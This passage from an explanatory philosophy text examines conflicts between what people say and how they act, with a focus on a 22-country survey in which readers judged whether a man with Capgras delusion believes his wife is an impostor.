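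Different answers can fit different cases. "Belief and fear" describes the visitor well, fragmentation suits Ben, and Sarah's case may require Schwitzgebel's pattern or Frankish's two kinds of belief. None of the six answers implies that the visitor is wrong to say she thinks the bridge is safe, though some imply that her report is incomplete. Her report would be false only if the state behind her trembling were her one belief about the bridge, and it would then be hard to explain why she walked onto it.

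### What do most people say?

*Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2017), the survey on which Stich collaborated, gave people in 22 countries a story in one of 17 languages. In the story, Don recovers well from a brain injury but tells his friends, family and doctors that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. Psychiatrists call this the Capgras delusion.

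Half of the participants read that Don now refused to eat with Katherine, go to the cinema with her or share a bed with her. The other half read that he still did all these things. Everyone then said whether Don believed Katherine was an impostor. Among the 5,554 people who understood the story, 91% said he believed it when his behaviour matched his words, and 80% said so when it didn't.

Rose and colleagues conclude that people rank the evidence about what someone believes. They suggest that people look first at what she sincerely asserts, and consider the rest of her behaviour only if she has asserted nothing or may not be sincere. Dictionary order works similarly, since the second letter of a word affects its place only when the first letters are the same.

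This seems right for most participants, but "disregard" is a little strong. If nobody had taken Don's behaviour into account, the two percentages should have been about the same, but it made a detectable difference in 16 of the 26 samples. The difference was usually small, though the behaviour lowered the figure by 27 percentage points in Mongolia and 34 in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. In Iran, people who read the conflicting version were divided. A minority evidently gives weight to what a person does, and its size varies from place to place.

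The study also used only one story. Don has a brain injury, and readers may have thought that he kept eating with Katherine out of habit, or that he was humouring the impostor. Readers could not answer that he partly believed she was an impostor, as Schwitzgebel might. Rose and colleagues checked only informally whether people took Don to be sincere. They suggest asking the same question about religious belief and implicit racism, and the answers would be a better guide to cases like Sarah's.

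Even so, the result weakens Stich's claim about folk psychology, because four out of five people who read the conflicting version still said Don believed it. If experiments showed that people had two stores, many of these participants would presumably say that the verbal store held their beliefs.

The result does not show that people have given up the same-state assumption. The story introduces Don's behaviour with the word "surprisingly", but it would surprise only someone who expects beliefs to guide action. People may expect beliefs to guide action in general and still allow exceptions. They may also treat a sincere assertion as the best evidence of a state that they suppose will eventually affect behaviour.

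The survey is also awkward for Jenson. He says that folk psychology gives us just as much reason to detect beliefs by behaviour as by speech, and he cites the saying that actions speak louder than words, but most participants went by the words. If people already have a rule for such conflicts, the two measures don't have equal standing, and their disagreement is less of a threat to the everyday concept of belief. Jenson can reply that a rule for using a word doesn't help a psychologist explain why Don keeps sitting down to dinner with a woman he calls an impostor. Katherine would have the same difficulty if she relied on what he says to decide whether to set a place for him.
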